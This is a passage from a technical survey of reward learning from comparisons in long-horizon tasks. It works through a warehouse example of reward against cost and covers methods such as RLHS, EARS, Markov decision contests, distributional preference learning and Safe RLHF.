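Waiting for the outcome avoids having to forecast it, but takes a year. *RLHS* (2025) tries to get some of the benefit sooner by showing evaluators a simulated future before they give feedback. People who rate an AI consultant straight after a conversation have to guess whether its advice will work out, which could favour advice that merely sounds good. In three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on feedback given after the simulation produced significantly better results for users than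 training on immediate feedback, while satisfaction stayed high.

The evaluation still depends on a forecast, but the simulator now makes it. If the language model simulating the year underestimates injuries in the same way as the model that wrote the plan, the evaluator will see a year with too few injuries. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss the causal relationships in processes with many stages, and a year in a warehouse is such a process.

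Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill take a different route, which they call EARS. They wanted to learn a reward function for tasks where trying out policies is slow or dangerous. The method works in two stages:

1. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a few measurable features. For pandemic rules, these might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. They also guess the range of each feature's total over the whole period.
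2. A program draws random totals from these ranges and treats each set as an imagined trajectory. It chooses pairs whose ranking is most uncertain given the verdicts so far, and that differ in at most two features. A comparer judges them, and the program fits a weight for each feature.

An imagined trajectory specifies the outcome directly, so the comparer doesn't have to forecast anything. It only has to judge whether, for instance, fewer critical cases are worth a stricter lockdown. Forecasting becomes a separate problem for whoever trains the policy. This is an advantage over judging plans, but the learned reward doesn't account for anything the two language models left out, and many of the imagined trajectories may be impossible. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill argue that verdicts on impossible trajectories can still be useful, but they leave open whether people can judge such trajectories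 sensibly.

The researchers tested the method on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two true reward functions for each. In the version without human verdicts, Gemini 3 compared the imagined trajectories after reading a written description of the goals. The researchers then measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 real trajectories, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an unrelated one. For the insulin reward that prioritised health, with a description that a careful person might write, the learned reward scored 0.85. A reward function that the language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27.

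Even with a more detailed description, written with access to the true reward, the correlations ranged from 0.20 on one traffic reward to 0.97 on the other. The researchers measured only rankings and did not train policies on the learned rewards, so the results don't show how an agent pursuing one of those rewards would behave.

Another test used the true reward to decide each comparison, and learning from imagined trajectories took no more comparisons than learning from real ones. This result is probably too favourable to imagined trajectories, because the researchers applied the true reward to them by first fitting a converted version of it to the ranking of the same 500 trajectories that they used for evaluation.

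A comparer can also read a record of what actually happened. It then doesn't need to forecast, but it has to find the few events that matter among thousands. If it knows the owners' exchange rate but notices only four in five units of cost, it will value year B at 7.2 and year C at 7, and rank them in the wrong order. The experiments on machine comparers described so far provide little evidence about this ability, because Klissarov and colleagues' model read one-line captions, Katkuri and colleagues' looked at single images, and Brocai and Becker's read school texts. A direct test would be to insert a known accident into one of two otherwise identical records of an agent's work and count how often the comparer chooses the record without it.

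### Comparing moments instead of scoring them

All these methods except direct policy training turn verdicts into scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) shows how to train an agent for a long task without converting the comparisons into scores. Its framework, the *Markov decision contest*, has states and actions like an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, but a *preference margin* $M$ replaces the reward. For two moments $x$ and $y$, each consisting of a state and an action, $M(x,y)$ is positive if $x$ is preferable and negative if $y$ is, and $M(x,y) = -M(y,x)$.

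In the long run, a policy $\pi$ spends some share $d_\pi(x)$ of its time at each moment $x$. It is optimal if it at least breaks even against any rival $\rho$:

$$\sum_{x,\,y} d_\pi(x)\, d_\rho(y)\, M(x,y) \ge 0.$$

If someone drew one random moment from each policy and compared them, the average margin would never favour the rival. An ordinary reward is the special case in which $M$ is the difference between the two moments' rewards. Other margins can contain cycles.

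Colaço Carr and colleagues prove three main results. They assume that, whatever fixed rule the agent follows, it ends up in a single set of states that it keeps revisiting.

- **No memory needed.** Some policy that looks only at the current state, and may choose at random, is optimal even among policies that use the whole history.
- **Exact solutions are feasible.** A linear program finds an optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of states times the number of actions. With 10 states and 4 actions there are over a million deterministic policies, but the program needs only 51 variables and 91 constraints.
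- **A simple algorithm converges.** After $K$ rounds, the largest average margin by which any rival can beat the policy is at most $4 M_{\max}\tau\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{A}|/K}$. Here $M_{\max}$ is the largest margin, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $\tau$ is larger when policies take longer to settle down. This result also requires that policies don't settle into a fixed rhythm.

The algorithm, *hedged policy iteration*, trains the policy against itself. In each round, it gives every moment a temporary reward equal to its average margin over the moments the current policy visits. It then makes actions with higher long-run value more likely. Finally, it returns a policy whose visits match the average over all rounds.

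The result about memory has a limitation, because the contest compares moments rather than whole years. For example, one policy could use a single coin toss each January to decide which half of the year has the shutdown, while another uses a separate toss for each half. Under both policies, each half-year has a 50% chance of a shutdown, so the contest treats them as equal. But the first always produces a good year, while the second produces a bad year, with two shutdowns or none, half the time. The contest can express cycles that no reward can, but it can distinguish these two policies only if the state includes memory.

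The experiments used 13 simulated robot tasks with a default length of 2,048 steps. In 11 of them, the margin was the difference in the task's usual reward. In the other two, the margins were cyclic. In one of these, a walking task, high posture beat speed, speed beat stability, and stability beat high posture, so the best policy spent a third of its time on each. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* similarly shows that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors equally often the only optimal policy.

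Colaço Carr and colleagues compared two versions of their algorithm with an earlier method, self-play preference optimisation. Over ten runs per task, one version learned significantly faster on seven of the 11 ordinary tasks and more slowly on one, while the other was faster on six and slower on one. Both were faster on the two tasks with cycles. The earlier method receives a preference signal only at the end of each attempt and spreads it evenly over all the steps, so part of the new versions' gain comes from more detailed information. When the researchers averaged the signal over increasingly long stretches, performance fell in most environments.

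The researchers, not the agent, supplied the preference function that produced the verdicts in these experiments. In a further test, the algorithms used preference models fitted to 100,000 comparisons per task, and the advantage over the older method remained, but those comparisons came from the same supplied functions. An agent that supplied its own margins would have to judge each moment without counting its later consequences. The algorithm adds those consequences itself, so the policy could count them twice if the agent's margins already included them.

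## How outcomes that differ in both reward and cost get ranked wrongly

Some comparisons don't depend on the exchange rate. Year A has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, so a year with a reward of 9 and a cost of 2 is worse on both counts. Year A *dominates* it, meaning that A is at least as good on both reward and cost, and better on one. If a comparer charges $k$ units of reward for each unit of cost, A's lead is

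$$(10 - k) - (9 - 2k) = 1 + k,$$

which is positive at any positive rate.

None of the four warehouse years dominates another. If one outcome has $\Delta r$ more reward and $\Delta c$ more cost than another, its score is higher by $\Delta r - k\,\Delta c$, where $k$ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost. It ranks higher when $k$ is below $\Delta r/\Delta c$ and lower when $k$ is above it. So if the right rate is $k^*$ and the comparer uses $\hat{k}$, the comparer ranks the pair wrongly exactly when $\Delta r/\Delta c$ lies between $\hat{k}$ and $k^*$.

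The owners' rate is 2. The table shows what happens if the comparer charges only 0.5.

| Pair | Extra reward | Extra cost | Ratio | Winner at 2 | Winner at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and B | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | B | D |
| D and A | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | A | D |
| B and A | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | A | B |
| D and C | 8 | 7 | 1.14 | C | D |
| B and C | 5 | 3 | 1.67 | C | B |
| A and C | 3 | 1 | 3.00 | A | A |

Five of the six ratios lie between 0.5 and 2, so the comparer gets five comparisons backwards and ranks the years D, B, A, C. An agent that picks the top-ranked year gets D, which is worth 1 to the owners, instead of A, which is worth 8.

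This ordering matches ranking by reward alone, so a search for coherence would accept it. Testing the comparer on dominated pairs doesn't reveal the error either, because it ranks them all correctly. If nine in ten test pairs are dominated, a comparer with a badly wrong rate still scores at least 90 per cent.

The rate doesn't have to be exact to give the right choice. An agent would pick A at any rate between 1 and 3. Above 3 it would pick C, which is worth only one unit less. But the damage from undercharging grows with the range of outcomes the agent can bring about. If it picks an outcome $i$ when the best one was $j$, the owners lose at most

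$$(k^* - \hat{k})(c_i - c_j),$$

the error in the rate times the extra cost. For D and A this limit is 9, and the actual loss is 7. Suppose the agent then finds a way to run a year with a reward of 30 and a cost of 25. At a rate of 0.5 that year is worth 17.5 and beats all the others, but the owners value it at −20. An error that does little harm among ordinary years can therefore do a lot once training has pushed the policy towards extreme ones.

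### Costs the comparer doesn't see

A reward model can end up with the wrong rate even if every verdict it learns from is correct. Suppose cost was 0.3 times reward in every training year. The owners' value, reward minus twice the cost, then equals 0.4 times reward. A model that ignores cost and scores each year at 0.4 times its reward fits the verdicts perfectly, and will also fit new years with the same ratio of cost to reward. But it ranks the four warehouse years D, B, A, C, and adding more comparisons between years with that ratio would not correct it.

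Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this kind of failure in three simulated robot tasks. They generated runs by adding noise to an expert policy and used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs per task, so the labels contained no human mistakes. They trained a reward model on these pairs, tested it on new ones, and then trained a policy on the learned reward.

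| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs (%) | Success with learned reward (%) | Success with true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6 | 10 | 83 |
| Feed a patient | 97.6 | 60 | 99 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8 | 1 | 97 |

In each task, the reward model scored the poor policy higher than the good one, so the fault lay in the learned reward, not in the policy's training. In the feeding task, nearly all the training runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, so a spoon behind the patient's head scored higher than one at the mouth. The test pairs came from the same kind of runs, so they didn't expose the mistake.

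In another experiment on the feeding task, the reward model couldn't observe the food, even though the food affected the verdicts. The resulting policy succeeded only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the reward model could observe everything that affected the verdicts. The robot moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted observations still succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so the policy failed because the reward model couldn't learn that spilling was bad without observing the food.

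Removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input helped a great deal in the reaching task, but not in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was relevant. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for straying from the training data, but this made performance worse. They recommend using training data with better coverage and collecting more comparisons as the policy learns. For the warehouse, that means including years in which reward and cost don't rise together.

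A comparer that knows the owners' rate but notices only one unit of cost in four effectively weights each unit of cost at 0.5, so it makes the same five mistakes. Uneven oversight is worse because it can reverse a ranking even when one year is better on both reward and cost. If the comparer sees all the costs of year A but none of the costs of the (9, 2) year, it values A at 8 and the other year at 9.

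### Costs that come late

Discounting can hide late costs, much as a short segment does, even when a comparer judges the whole outcome. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a cost 500 steps away counts for $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 per cent, of the same cost now.

If a comparer knows the right rate $k^*$, but the cost arrives $T$ steps after the reward, its effective rate is $k^*\gamma^T$. With daily steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the owners' rate of 2 falls to 1 after 69 days and to 0.5 after 138. An agent that skips repairs in January and pays for the breakdowns in June would therefore judge the year roughly as if it had the wrong exchange rate. The effects of overlooking costs and discounting them multiply, so a comparer that notices only half the costs also has an effective rate of 0.5 if they arrive 69 days after the reward. The owners may care less about later costs too,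 so discounting is a mistake when the comparer discounts more steeply than they do.

A comparer can also forget what happened early in a run. Tien and colleagues simulated a short-sighted comparer that discounted earlier steps at 0.99, so that the end of a run counted most. They also simulated one that chose at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, one that skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and one that answered wrongly 10 per cent of the time. With these kinds of noise, the reward model generally stayed accurate on new pairs, but the policy performed much worse. Someone comparing year-long records could forget an accident in January and also fail to foresee the consequences of one in December.

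### Weights that vary from one comparison to the next

A comparer whose rate is right on average can also produce the wrong ranking. Suppose that in 60 per cent of contexts one outcome is better than another by 1, and in the other 40 per cent it is worse by 10. It wins most comparisons even though it is worse by 3.4 on average. A verdict records which outcome won but not by how much, so the many small wins outweigh the fewer large losses.

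*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects the verdicts but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who gave the verdict, what they were asked to judge, or their mood. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. The poorer minority needs the information badly. Training on everyone's verdicts teaches the chatbot to leave it out, although including it would do more good on average.

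They prove that if the data cover every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks outcomes by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an outcome beats the others. This follows from the property described earlier, that each outcome's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An outcome with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it must also have won more often.

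The warehouse example shows how far this can depart from the average. Suppose the comparer deducts 0.5 per unit of cost in 60 per cent of contexts and 4.25 in the other 40 per cent, so its average rate is 2. It ranks the years D, B, A, C at 0.5 and in the reverse order, C, A, B, D, at 4.25.

| Year | Average chance of beating another year (%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| D | 60 | 1 |
| B | 53 | 6 |
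| A | 47 | 8 |
| C | 40 | 7 |

The fit ranks D first, as it would if the comparer had given injuries a weight of 0.5 in every comparison. A language model could produce verdicts like these if its weight on injuries changes with the wording of the question or the persona in its prompt.

Hidden context doesn't always cause wrong rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit ranks outcomes by their average value if the noise in each outcome's value is independent, has the same distribution for every outcome, and meets a mild condition on the shape of that distribution. But when the rate varies, the noise is proportional to cost. Year C has no cost, so its value doesn't vary, while the value of year D varies seven times as much as that of year A. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover outcomes in which reward and cost conflict.

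More data or a better algorithm can't solve this in general. Suppose the higher of the comparer's two rates were 100 instead of 4.25. The comparer would still rank the years C, A, B, D in those contexts, so every verdict would be the same, but its average rate would be 40.3 and C would have the highest average value instead of A. No method that uses only the verdicts could distinguish the two comparers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that comparisons with hidden context don't always determine the ordering by average value. They add that the average isn't always the right target, since it can give too much influence to a few people with extreme preferences.

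Their remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each outcome instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that the judgments depend on a hidden factor. They tested this on a public collection of comparisons between chatbot replies, in which people judged half the pairs on helpfulness and honesty and the other half on harmlessness. They then checked how often each reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful.

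| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful reply (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness verdicts, single score | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness verdicts, single score | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both, single score | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Both, range of scores, average | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Both, range of scores, near the bottom | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Judging each reply by a score near the bottom of its estimated range (the lowest 1 per cent) improved the results, but estimating the range didn't help by itself. Using the low score penalises replies that do well on one criterion and badly on the other. This requires no record of who judged what, so it would suit pooled machine verdicts. However, somebody still has to decide how cautious to be, and that decision determines how much a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on the other.

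### A limit is not a price

So far, enough extra reward has always made up for extra cost. Owners may instead have a limit, such as forbidding any year with a cost above 5. Among the four original years, only D breaks this limit, and D already comes last under a linear penalty of twice the cost, so that penalty fits all six verdicts. If the agent discovers a year with a reward of 40 and a cost of 6, its value under the penalty is 40 − 12 = 28, far above A's 8, although the owners forbid it.

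Raising the penalty doesn't solve the problem. Rejecting (40, 6) in favour of A requires

$$40 - 6k < 10 - k,$$

so $k$ must be above 6. But the owners also prefer A to C, which requires $k$ to be below 3. No single rate fits both verdicts. The owners' preferences have a step in them at a cost of 5, and a straight line can't represent it.

A separate penalty for crossing the limit can work if it is large enough. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, consider users who want different things but all avoid the same unsafe actions. If an unsafe action brings a penalty $K$, a trajectory has $L$ steps, and no step's reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in either direction, then

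$$K > 2L\,r_{\max}$$

guarantees that every user prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. A model that learns from unlimited verdicts by such users will rank them that way too. The penalty has to grow with the horizon, because a longer trajectory offers more reward to outweigh it. With 365 steps worth at most 0.1 each, it would have to exceed 73.

The learned reward also reflects the majority's other preferences. In one simulated task, users who wanted the robot to stand still supplied ten times as much data as those who wanted it to run, and both groups wanted it to stay out of certain areas. The reward model learned to penalize entering those areas, but it also overrated standing still. Adding such a reward to a new task's reward can therefore make the robot safe but bad at the task. The result also depends heavily on how the developer weights the two rewards.

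Lin and Brown learn a set of skills from the verdicts instead of adding the rewards. Each skill should respect the shared limit, so they then train a policy to choose among the skills using only the new task's reward. Across six simulated tasks, the two versions of their method earned 92 and 93 per cent as much reward as a method that knew the true limit, with 2 and 3 per cent as many violations as a method that ignored safety. Using an equally weighted sum of rewards gave 82 per cent as much reward and 5 per cent as many violations, measured against the same two methods.

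A program gave all of these verdicts using the true rewards, so the experiments needed no human labels, but the true rewards had to be known. When the researchers flipped some verdicts at random, safety got worse while task performance hardly changed. Errors in machine verdicts are therefore a concern, because a developer who watched only the task reward wouldn't notice the loss of safety. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) also separates shared limits from individual aims, but uses experts' demonstrations instead of comparisons.

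### Learning reward and cost separately

Another approach is to ask separate questions about reward and cost. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used it to train a chatbot. Crowdworkers marked a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness verdicts trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, while the harmlessness verdicts and the safety labels trained a cost model $C$ with the loss

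$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the pairs. Here $y_w$ is the more harmful reply of the two, $y_l$ is the less harmful one, and $s$ is +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which leaves the zero point of the scores open. The other two fix it by pushing harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below. In effect, they compare each reply with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary.

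Ideally, every reply would have a cost below zero, but this is hard to enforce in training. Dai and colleagues instead limit the average cost $J_C$, which includes an adjustable safety margin, and maximise the average reward $J_R$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the chatbot's parameters. The multiplier $\lambda$ is an exchange rate that training adjusts automatically. It rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once the cost is under it.

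Over three rounds, the method cut the share of harmful replies on the researchers' test prompts from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, according to human labels, and raised human ratings of helpfulness by 364 Elo points. The researchers also tried seven fixed exchange rates between reward and cost, from 0.01 to 100. None matched the adjustable one, although GPT-4, not people, judged that comparison. Asking separate questions also made crowdworkers more consistent. They agreed with each other on 69 per cent of helpfulness verdicts and 67 per cent of safety verdicts, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall verdict.

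People supplied all the training labels, so these results don't show that the method works with machine verdicts. In Lin and Brown's simulations, though, a program gave separate verdicts about safety alone, and even simply adding the learned safety reward to the task reward did about as well as the method that knew the true limit. That result is encouraging, but the program based its verdicts on the correct costs, and a language model might not.

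The method requires someone to set a cost limit instead of an exchange rate. A limit on average cost also allows individual outcomes to exceed it. If the warehouse's average cost can be at most 5, the most rewarding policy is to run year B half the time and year D the other half, for an average reward of 13.5. The multiplier settles at 0.75, where B and D score equally. Year D exceeds the limit, but it still happens every other year. If the limit applied to each year, the agent would always choose B, which is worth 6 to owners who also care about costs below 5. To choose A, the agent would still need the owners' exchange rate.

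Whether a policy meets a limit on average cost also depends on the sizes of the costs, which are harder to learn than their order. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that Bradley–Terry cost models underestimate the costs of rare disasters. Suppose nine trajectories out of ten are one unit under the limit and the tenth is 20 over. The average is 1.1 over, so the policy is unsafe. A cost model that gets the first nine right but puts the tenth only 5 over still ranks every trajectory correctly and marks the tenth as unsafe, but it puts the average 0.4 under the limit, so the policy appears safe.

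The method addresses this by requiring unsafe trajectories to score above some margin instead of just above zero, which stretches the upper end of the learned costs. During training, it adjusts the margin until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labelled share. The table shows the true average cost of the resulting policies on three navigation tasks.

| Task | Limit | Ordinary Bradley–Terry cost model | With the margin | True costs known |
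|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 26.97 | 18.50 | 20.70 |
| Push | 35 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 36.17 |
| Button | 40 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 38.25 |

The ordinary model exceeded the limit on five of six robot tasks, while the new method stayed under it on all six but earned somewhat less reward each time. The margin needs tuning. On the two tasks where Li and colleagues varied it, a margin of 1 worked best and a margin of 2 made the policy too cautious. Matching the share of unsafe trajectories also doesn't account for how unsafe they are, since a year that exceeds the limit by 1 unit counts the same as a year that exceeds it by 100. The method also needs safety labels for trajectories, which unlabelled comparisons don't provide, and it assumes those labels contain no mistakes.

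*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects to learning costs from comparisons because an annotator who sees two harmless replies must still call one of them more harmful. It instead trains its cost model on labels for single replies. The objection applies fully to a cost model that learns from comparisons alone, but only partly to the one by Dai and colleagues, whose safety labels let both replies score below zero, which marks them as harmless.

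Other work enforces the cost limit differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to satisfy it with high probability, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates a reply. The second approach could be convenient if the owners often change their minds. But both rely on a learned cost model, so neither can correct for costs that the cost model misses.

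### Letting the comparer decline

A comparer that has to name a winner must use some exchange rate between reward and cost, even if it has no good reason to choose a particular one. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows four verdicts: the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. It treats "incomparable" as evidence that the objectives conflict, whereas the usual practice is to discard such pairs.

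Their model extends Bradley–Terry by giving each trajectory a utility for each objective. With two objectives, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the first trajectory's advantage on each. The probability of each verdict is proportional to $e$ raised to its score:

| Verdict | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | $(\delta_1 + \delta_2)/2$ |
| Second is better | $-(\delta_1 + \delta_2)/2$ |
| Equally good | $\alpha$ |
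| Incomparable | $\gamma\,\lvert\delta_1 - \delta_2\rvert/\sqrt{2} + \beta$ |

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how readily the comparer gives the last two verdicts, and $\gamma$ describes how sensitive it is to conflict. This example uses the owners' rate of 2, with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. Year A is ahead of the (9, 2) year by 1 on reward and 2 on cost, so the comparer prefers A 62 per cent of the time and calls them incomparable 20 per cent of the time. Against D, year A is 5 behind on reward and 12 ahead on cost, so the comparer answers "incomparable" 92 per cent of the time and chooses A in nearly all the remaining cases.

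Those remaining cases still contain an exchange rate. The log-odds between the two clear verdicts equal $\delta_1 + \delta_2$, which for A and D is 7, the gap between the owners' values. Drago and colleagues prove that the verdicts from sufficiently varied comparisons determine this sum for every trajectory, up to a constant. But the sum reflects the comparer's own exchange rate, so a machine comparer with the wrong rate would pass it on.

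The verdicts determine the separate objectives less completely. With two objectives, the learner can recover them except for the size of the conflict between them, but can't tell which is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the same verdicts. A developer who wanted to cap the cost would therefore need outside information even to identify it.

Fitting the model is also harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that treats incomparability sensibly has a convex, bowl-shaped loss, which would guarantee a single best solution. Training may therefore stop at a worse solution, and their bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable verdicts and doesn't shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give an efficient way to find the best solution. This could matter for language models, because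 Mahajan and colleagues found that models often didn't choose between values when they were allowed not to.

With two objectives, Drago and colleagues guarantee that a policy chosen by weighting the learned utilities is *Pareto optimal*, meaning no other policy dominates it. This would rule out the (9, 2) year but not A, B, C or D, so somebody would still have to choose among those four. The work is mostly theoretical, illustrated with a small grid world, and it assumes a human expert. It remains to be tested whether a language model outputs "incomparable" when objectives conflict or just when the question is difficult for it.

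### Asking about the right pairs

If the owners will answer a few questions, the agent can use the flip rule to choose them. Each answer shows whether the owners' exchange rate is above or below the ratio of the pair they compared, so the most useful pair has a ratio in the middle of the range still possible. Suppose the agent knows only that the rate lies between 0 and 5. It first describes two years that differ by one unit of cost and 2.5 units of reward. The owners choose the year with more reward, so their rate is below 2.5. The agent then describes a pair with a ratio of 1.25, and the owners choose the year with less cost, so their rate is between 1.25 and 2.5.

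Those two answers identify the best of the four years, since A ranks first at any rate between 1 and 3. A third question, at a ratio of 1.875, narrows the range to between 1.875 and 2.5, which determines the full ranking. Six questions would determine the rate to within 0.08. The imagined trajectories of Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill make such pairs easy to construct, because a program can choose the totals directly.

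This calculation assumes that the owners never make mistakes, but pairs near the right rate are the hardest to judge. By the sixth question, the two years differ in value by only 0.05, so under the Bradley–Terry model the owners would choose the better one just 51 per cent of the time. Making the differences in reward and cost 20 times larger keeps their ratio the same and raises this to 72 per cent. But then one year costs 20 units more than the other, which is unrealistic and might exceed a limit.

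Questions near the suspected exchange rate would also miss a limit on cost, because they involve modest rewards. To find a limit, the agent has to pair a large reward with a cost that may be unacceptable, such as by offering (40, 6) against A. If the owners still choose A, a linear penalty can't represent what they want. If the agent answered these questions itself, it would learn only its own exchange rate and limits.
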